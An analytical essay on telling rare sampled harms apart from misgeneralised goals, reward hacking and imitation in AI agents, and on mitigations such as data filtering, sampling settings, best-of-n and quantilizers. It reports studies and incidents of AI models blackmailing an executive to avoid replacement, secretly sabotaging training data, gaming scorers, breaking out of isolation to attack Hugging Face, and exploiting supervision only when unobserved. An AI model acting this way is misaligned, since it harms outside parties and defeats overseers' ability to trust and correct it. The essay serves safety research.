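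A misgeneralised goal with a rare trigger can look like a rare sampled harm. Suppose an agent diverts a payment whenever an invoice arrives on the last day of the financial year. Such thefts are rare over the year. If the operator reruns the agent a week later in a sandbox that shows the current date, none of 1,000 reruns will produce a theft, though every one would if the original date were restored. An operator who gets no thefts should therefore restore as many details of the original situation as possible before concluding that the theft was a rare sample.

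The opposite mistake is to infer a goal from a high rate of harm. If the context contains a long record of clerks stealing from a company that cheats them, theft may be the typical continuation. A model that faithfully imitates human text, with no aim of its own, might then steal in 7 of 10 reruns, and lowering the temperature would make the thefts more frequent.

One way to tell these two explanations apart is to keep the record of stealing but make theft pointless, for example by saying that the bank will reverse any payment to a private account within the hour. An agent that wants the money in that account should stop or find another route, while one that is continuing a pattern may well go on stealing. This test isn't conclusive, because a model that imitates clerks realistically would also take the reversals into account and might stop too. Another test is to offer an honest way to get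 the money, such as a bonus claim. An agent that wants money should file the claim, while one playing an embittered clerk may prefer to steal.

A low rate within a single context can also be ambiguous. An agent with a wrong goal might steal only when it judges that nobody will notice, and sampling makes that judgement vary, so it could steal in just 2 of 1,000 reruns. The operator could test this by making detection clearly less likely. If the rate rises to 50 percent, the agent was probably weighing the risk, or imitating people who do.

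### Reward as a rival explanation

The agent in the coin game learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, but developers can also reward the wrong behaviour. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that people trained to grasp a ball with a claw by rating its attempts. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, so the raters rewarded it. Researchers call this reward hacking.

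Harm learned this way may be rare in human text or absent from it. Suppose the invoice agent's developers rewarded it for each invoice it cleared by the deadline, and their grader never checked whether the supplier had delivered. The agent could learn to approve every invoice. It would do so in most reruns, its base model would not, and its harms would have a common purpose. In most of the tests, it would therefore look like an agent with a misgeneralised goal.

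The most informative test is to change how the agent expects to be scored. If it starts rejecting undelivered orders once it reads that an auditor will score the month's work, the score was probably driving its behaviour. If it keeps approving them, the approvals may have become a habit. Ngo and colleagues also warn that an agent that understands its supervision could behave as intended most of the time and exploit flaws only where it predicts nobody will notice. Its overall rate of harmful actions would be low, as with rare samples from the tail, but its rate in those situations would be high.

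An investigator sometimes can't tell reward hacking from a misgeneralised goal by behaviour alone. Suppose an agent has learned to get its work marked as passed, by cheating if necessary. If the graders in training sometimes passed work that involved cheating, the reward was faulty. If they never did, the agent generalised wrongly from a good reward, as in the coin game. The agent would act the same way in both cases, so the investigator would need the training records to tell which had happened.

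### Blackmail in a written scenario

The best-known tests of unrequested harm come from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. In one scenario, a model reads and sends email for a company. It learns from the emails that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Nobody asks the model to threaten him, but several leading models of the time blackmailed him in most runs. In a second scenario, the model has an opportunity to commit corporate espionage.

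A harm that occurs in most runs isn't a rare output in that context. But the context is strange, and critics object that the researchers contrived it by threatening the model and giving it a secret, a way to use that secret and few other options. The scenario also follows a familiar plot in human writing, in which an employee who is about to lose his job discovers his boss's affair and usually turns to blackmail. A model that reproduces such stories faithfully could therefore blackmail at a high rate without any wish to survive.

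In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues applied the rerun test to the blackmail scenario. They collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four open models that write out their reasoning before acting. They then restarted the model 100 times from each sentence of that reasoning, at a temperature of 0.7, to see which sentences changed the outcome.

Removing the content of sentences about the models' own survival hardly changed how often they chose blackmail, and the models easily dropped these sentences when restarted. Sentences in which the models planned the threat had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk of survival was mostly a justification after the fact. This weakens the claim that a survival goal caused the blackmail, although a goal could affect a model's choices without appearing in any one sentence.

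Macar and colleagues also found that inserting a sentence they had written, such as one expressing doubt, changed the outcome much less than inserting a similar sentence sampled from the model at that point. Investigators who edit an agent's reasoning by hand could therefore underestimate how much that reasoning affects the outcome.

Later models behave differently in these scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a replication in which every model refused to commit espionage. In the blackmail scenario, some responses reached the length limit partway through what read like a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios. Developers may have trained their models to handle the published ones, so these refusals are weak evidence of how the models would act in an unfamiliar scenario.

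Anthropic has since tested models as research agents inside an AI laboratory. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced part of a training run's data with zeros, let the run appear successful, and admitted this only when asked directly. Several other models also intervened without permission but disclosed it. Gemini's secrecy makes confusion a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the behaviour came from a goal or from stories about sabotage in its training data.

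Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, make a more general version of the objection about contrived scenarios. In their example, a test paragraph tells a model it will be retired tomorrow and asks whether it will copy itself. A working agent would instead see lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email that mentions an update, and it would have to notice the threat and think of copying itself without any suggestion. They are criticising tests that only ask a model what it would do, whereas Lynch and colleagues gave their models tools. But the blackmail scenario still presents the crucial facts much more neatly than a real inbox would, so its rates can't serve as estimates for ordinary work.

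### The attack on Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 are harder to dismiss as contrived, because the agents acted on real systems. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant to isolate them, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

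The share of agents that joined depends on which agents are counted. On the message board, 58 percent of all agents joined, as did over 90 percent of the 533 active at the height of the attack. Of all the agents OpenAI launched, at most about 3.5 percent joined, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

If 1,200 agents had each joined independently with a probability of one in 1,000, one or two would have taken part. In fact 700 did, which rules out independent rare samples. The agents weren't independent because they read the same messages. The share taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after one agent showed that a way in worked, so attacking was normal in that context. The starting point wasn't especially unusual either. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended, and the agents that looked for ways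 to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

Confusion doesn't explain it either, because agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. Their ethical doubts rarely stopped them, though one agent refused to take part. No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human.

Most agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported OpenAI's early account that its agents had broken in to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that learning how the automated scorer worked was the more important motive. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. These counts are rough because the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the transcripts and didn't check its classifications in detail.

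The agents' mistaken beliefs about the scorer provide better evidence. Within hours they had worked out answers that would have passed, but they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer because they believed it would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. This belief came from their reading of a research paper, and as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI made no such check. The agents' efforts to pass this supposed check are what one would expect if the anticipated score was driving them.

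Simple reward-seeking doesn't explain all the behaviour. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help others, and 21 of the 100 cited helping their peers as a reason for joining. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and this training may have carried over. A generally malicious persona doesn't fit well either. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed it as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

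Imitation of people could also have contributed. One agent wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", which is much like an excuse people have often made. I think the most likely main cause is training that rewarded passing scores, and that the example of other agents made it easier to join in, but this is a judgement from transcripts. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack, and investigating how training had produced the behaviour was outside their remit. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't query the model either. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May, so it would help to know whether those runs earned higher rewards.

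### Ten runs out of 122

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran seven models on simulated hacking challenges 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attacked a software project, and a human reviewer stopped the attack. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases the same day.

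The average of 8 percent conceals large differences between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

A gap this large between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Nine runs may therefore represent fewer than nine separate decisions to break the rules, and 21 percent can't be taken as the chance that a fresh copy of Mythos 5 would break them.

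The one harmful GPT-5.6 Sol run could have been a rare output, since one event in 35 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 15 percent. Only reruns from just before the model acted could narrow this down. For Mythos 5, the simulated reruns by Järviniemi and colleagues rule out a rare sample at the point of attack. Mythos 5 usually stopped when told not to attack, which makes a fixed aim of harming outsiders unlikely.

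AISI's explanation is that the agent was trying to finish its task. Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, but it also broke the rules in some runs where the instructions were correct. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", a good name for granting a request in a way nobody would have accepted. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that its targets were real. If it took them for part of the exercise, it was mistaken about its situation, whatever its goals were.

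The tests done so far can't show whether Mythos 5 learned to prioritise finishing the task because its rewards were faulty or because it generalised wrongly from good rewards. No one has published a comparison with its base model, which would show how much of the behaviour was there before post-training. METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including how training and deployment conditions gave rise to the agents' motives.

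## Reducing the chance of harm, and what each method leaves

A developer can first make theft rarer when choosing the training text. After post-training, whoever runs the agent can change how it samples outputs, or sample several and keep one.

### Changing the training text

Removing thefts from the training text should make a faithful generative model steal less. Suppose one clerk in 1,000 steals in the original text, and a filter removes 90 percent of the thefts and none of the honest payments. About one clerk in 10,000 then steals in the filtered text, and so in the model's output. The filter misses some thefts, such as those that look like ordinary ledger entries. A real model may generalise from other crimes in the text to theft by clerks, in which case its theft rate would fall less than tenfold.

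Filtering training data works well against specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents about dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained several words from a list, about 8 percent of the total. A gentler version sent those documents to a small classifier instead, which used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. The models had little knowledge of the removed topics, and filtering did not reduce their performance on others. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed. But they could still use the dangerous information when a prompt supplied it.

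Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, got a similar result with less loss of other capabilities by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless test case. Their largest filtered models knew about as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

Theft needs little specialised knowledge, because a model that can pay a supplier can also pay someone else. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training text works for precise facts found in a small part of it, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. They point to other experiments in which models that had never seen toxic text were sometimes easier to trick after safety training. In the 2025 paper *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, adding toxic text to the training data made a base model more toxic, but a model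 trained on 10 percent toxic text was easier to detoxify than one trained on clean text, perhaps because a model needs to represent a behaviour to avoid it.

More bad text can also make later training riskier. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of "bad" examples in an artificial world of simple tasks. When the researchers later trained the model to misbehave on one hard task, the misbehaviour spread further in models that had seen more bad examples at the start. The spread, measured relative to the change on the trained task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. Nobody has repeated this with large language models, which would require training many of them from scratch.

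Developers can also rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn harmful web pages into explanations of why the content was harmful, and into dialogues in which an assistant refuses to help. They also put a marker in front of harmful passages, so that they could later steer the model away from continuations likely to produce the marker. Together with filtering, these methods cut the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. The model also refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

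### Adding text about well-behaved AI

An agent whose instructions describe it as an AI may draw more on stories about AI than on stories about clerks. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. The researchers removed most text about AI for one model. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1 percent of the training data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The researchers gave each model scenarios with one acceptable and one misaligned option. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before any post-training.

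| Text about AI | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Many of the added documents described an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model's training data contained almost no examples of an AI in such a situation.

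The difference survived post-training on example conversations and preferred answers. With a system prompt asking for good conduct, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on unaltered text. Strangely, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on unaltered text.

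The good examples lowered scores on tests of general ability by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points. A developer wouldn't have to restart base training, because adding the examples only in the last 1 percent of it worked nearly as well. But Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, and every question listed the harmful option, so the 9 percent is weak evidence of how often an invoice agent would steal. Their method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

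Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that small amounts of later training could undo such effects, even in a model with about 110 billion parameters. They trained the model on documents about a shipping dispatcher that obeys a charter even when ignoring it would be more profitable. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions for which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of those decisions with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13 percent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a chat test would have missed the change.

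The documents also had less effect in situations that the fine-tuning examples didn't cover. The model followed two rules for such situations 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without the documents. In a smaller model, the documents raised adherence to the charter by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. For an invoice agent, a few rewards for paying quickly without checking might outweigh many documents about honest bookkeeping.

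*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a more encouraging result for agents, from an Anthropic experiment on a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat for reward. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat but not on agentic tasks. Training on documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character eliminated the wider misalignment, though this kind of text may not stop the cheating itself.

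Developers' filters may not cover theft. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves detecting individual harms to future work.

### Temperature, greedy decoding and truncation

Changing the sampling routine takes much less work than changing the training text. An operator can lower the temperature, decode greedily, or use truncation, which removes the least likely tokens before each draw and rescales the probabilities of the rest. According to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p.

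*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) gives an example in which the next word of an English text could be "fox", "dog", "cube" or the Chinese word for fox. Top-p sampling with p set to 0.7 removes the Chinese word, leaving the other three with probabilities of about 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21. Top-p sampling also stops the simplest theft. If the supplier's first digit has probability 0.999 and the private account's has 0.001, setting p to 0.95 keeps only the supplier's digit.

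But truncation applies to tokens, and a harmful act can be made of tokens that are each fairly likely. Suppose the agent makes four choices, each with three options of probability 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 10 percent options are to note that the supplier's bank details may be out of date, to search old emails for new ones, to trust an unverified message, and to change the record without asking anyone. The agent then pays a fraudster. The chance of all four is

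0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

Top-p sampling at 0.95 doesn't change this, because the two likelier options have a combined probability of only 0.9, so the sampler also keeps the third. Setting p to 0.9 would remove the third option every time, but it would also remove unlikely but useful choices, such as asking a colleague.

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the probability of each 10 percent choice to about 2.2 percent, and that of the whole sequence to about one in 4.5 million. Adding top-p sampling at 0.95 removes the sequence entirely only if the routine applies the temperature first. The two likelier options then add up to about 0.98, so the routine drops the third. If it truncates first, the third option remains. A developer should therefore record the order as well as the settings.

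Truncation also does little to prevent harm that is spread over many options. In the earlier example, an agent pays the supplier with probability 0.4 and each of 100 private accounts with probability 0.006. If each account number were one token, top-p sampling at 0.95 would remove only eight of the accounts and lower the chance of theft from 60 to 58 percent.

In published tests, moderate temperatures hardly affect how often models refuse harmful requests. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) found no significant difference between greedy decoding and a temperature of 0.7. In *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), a Llama 3 model sampled with top-p at 0.9 refused 99.1 percent of malicious requests at temperature zero and 99.6 percent at 0.8. The tests include too few answers to show whether a rare harm has become ten times rarer, and they don't cover harmful actions that nobody requested.

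Higher temperatures can weaken refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes generating the start of the greedy answer first and returning that answer if it is a refusal. Otherwise the model starts again at high temperature. This method wouldn't protect the invoice agent, whose greedy output is normally an honest payment rather than a refusal. But its developer could similarly use greedy decoding for account numbers and ordinary sampling for everything else.

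Greedy decoding fixes one output for each context, so it removes the output tail but leaves the context tail. Suppose an agent processes a million invoices. On 100 of them, it steals by paying one particular private account with probability 0.6, and on the rest it steals with probability 0.001. At temperature 1, it would commit about 1,060 thefts. Greedy decoding would reduce this to 100, but the agent would steal every time it processed one of those 100 invoices. An outsider who found one of them could submit it repeatedly and be paid each time.

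### Picking the best of several outputs

In best-of-n sampling, the model produces n complete outputs and a scorer picks the one it rates highest. The chosen output can be harmful only if at least one of the n is harmful. With independent draws and a harm probability of p, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

Best-of-n sampling can multiply the probability of harm by at most n. If one output in a million is a theft and n is 100, the probability of selecting a theft is at most about one in 10,000. It reaches that level if the scorer ranks every theft above every honest payment. If the scorer ranks every honest payment above every theft, a theft is selected only when all 100 outputs are thefts, which is practically impossible. If the scores are unrelated to whether an output is a theft, the probability stays at one in a million.

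This guarantee is stronger than a limit on KL divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines the usual formula for best-of-n's divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 nats for n = 100. With the same divergence, a model retrained by some other method could raise the probability of a theft from one in a million to about 30 percent. Best-of-100 can't, because it limits the increase for every output separately. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds measures that give more weight to the outputs whose probability rises most. The strictest of these bounds approaches ln n, which is the n-fold limit in logarithmic form.

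The limit applies to whatever the scorer compares, whether single choices or complete runs. Suppose the agent draws ten options at each of the four choices above, and the scorer ranks careless options highest because they clear the invoice sooner. The agent then has a 65 percent chance of taking a careless option at each choice, and about an 18 percent chance of doing so at all four. If the scorer had compared ten complete runs instead, the chance of selecting a run with all four careless options would have been at most one in 1,000.

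A larger n also gives the scorer more chances to make a mistake. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that with an imperfect scorer, true quality typically rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that larger n increasingly favoured robot actions whose scores were too high. With 75 candidates, the researchers tried choosing at random, weighted towards higher scores, instead of always taking the highest. This helped modestly, but no single weighting was best for both safety and task completion.

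*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts points from unusual outputs, on the assumption that the scorer is reliable mainly on typical ones. The penalty could exclude a bizarre payment, but a theft disguised as ordinary work would lose few points.

Selection can also use several models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) draws an output from one of k models at random and computes the probability that each model gives it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After a set number of rejections, it returns nothing.

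Suppose two models steal once in a million invoices and a third steals once in 1,000. A random choice among the three would produce a theft about once in 3,000 invoices. With s = 2, the method accepts only about 0.3 percent of these thefts and nearly all honest payments, so the final rate is about one in a million. But models that learned from the same human text may share the same tail, and the method can't remove a harm that they are all equally likely to produce.

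### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, introduced by Jessica Taylor in 2015, makes the trade-off between performance and safety explicit. It starts with a base distribution over actions, such as those a human clerk might take, and ranks the actions by how well they are expected to do the task. It then samples from the top fraction q, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the method in its announcement, *New paper* (2015), as a compromise between a human and a maximiser, which always chooses the highest-ranked action.

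Each action that stays in the top fraction has its probability divided by q, except that an action on the boundary may get less. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If actions can do harm but can't do negative harm, the expected harm also rises at most 1/q times. With q = 0.01 and a base rate of one theft in a million invoices, the quantilizer steals at most

10⁻⁶ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁴,

or once in 10,000. Over a million invoices, that is up to 100 expected thefts instead of one.

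*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates quantilizing with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple picked at random from the heap is very likely safe. Quantilizing is like picking at random from the shiniest 1 percent. If the rotten apple is among them, the chance of picking it is a hundred times higher, but still small if the heap is large enough.

The guarantee depends on the base policy already being acceptably safe. If the base distribution were the clerks, one in 1,000 of whom steals, the quantilizer could steal on up to 10 percent of invoices. The bound is useless on any invoice where the base policy steals at least 1 percent of the time. A developer would also have to estimate the base rate, which takes many samples when the harm is rare.

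Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, expresses the trade-off in terms of performance. Let k be the base policy's average loss from harms that the score ignores. If unscored effects are never beneficial, then

average true performance ≥ average score − k/q.

Suppose each theft costs £10,000 and there is one theft per million invoices. Then k is one penny per invoice, and with q = 0.01 the expected loss could rise to £1 per invoice. In that worst case, choosing among the top 1 percent of actions is worthwhile only if it improves the work by more than 99 pence per invoice.

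Taylor proved that no other strategy gives a better guarantee under these conditions. But Carey showed that if unscored effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee. The base policy's unscored benefits might offset its harms, and a quantilizer could discard the benefits while keeping the harms.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a program trained to maximise those points leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than score-maximising programs in all three games. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, one of which was the only game that met the conditions for the guarantee. The quantilizers tested were only approximations, and none of the games included a one-in-a-million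 harm.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the invoice agent quantilizes three separate steps at q = 0.01, the probability of a particular three-step fraud can rise a millionfold. Quantilizing complete runs instead limits the increase to 100-fold. One way to do this is to draw 1,000 runs and pick one at random from the best ten. If each run is harmful with probability p, the sample contains 1,000p harmful runs on average. Each has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so the chosen run is harmful with probability at most 100p. Picking the best of 100 runs has the same limit and needs a tenth as many runs.

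### Slips, personas and rare contexts

Changing the sampling settings works well against independent slips. For example, truncation or greedy decoding removes a wrong digit that has probability 0.001, without extra computation. For slips made of several ordinary choices, a scorer that compares complete runs and checks account numbers would work better. If the scorer can't recognise theft, the developer should keep the number of runs it compares (n) small, because selecting from more runs may then increase the chance of harm.

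Lowering the temperature can make harm more likely once a model has adopted a persistent dishonest persona. In the earlier example of a 20-step fraud, an agent with such a persona takes each step with probability 0.95 and finishes the fraud 36 percent of the time. If each step has one honest alternative, lowering the temperature to 0.5 at that point raises the probability of each step to about 0.997 and the chance of completion to about 95 percent. It would be better to make the persona less likely in the first place, through added text and post-training. Comparing several runs from fresh starts can also help, since a scorer that reads a whole run has 20 chances to notice the fraud.

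Rare contexts are the hardest for any of these methods to handle. If an agent steals on a certain invoice with probability 0.7, even best-of-10 with a scorer that recognises every theft would leave a 2.8 percent chance that all ten outputs are thefts. Added text and post-training might help, but the experiments by Baines and colleagues suggest that they are unreliable where nobody has demonstrated the right behaviour. The developer has to search for such invoices and train on the ones that turn up. For invoices the search misses, payment software that checks account numbers can still block the theft, provided the agent can't edit the supplier's record.
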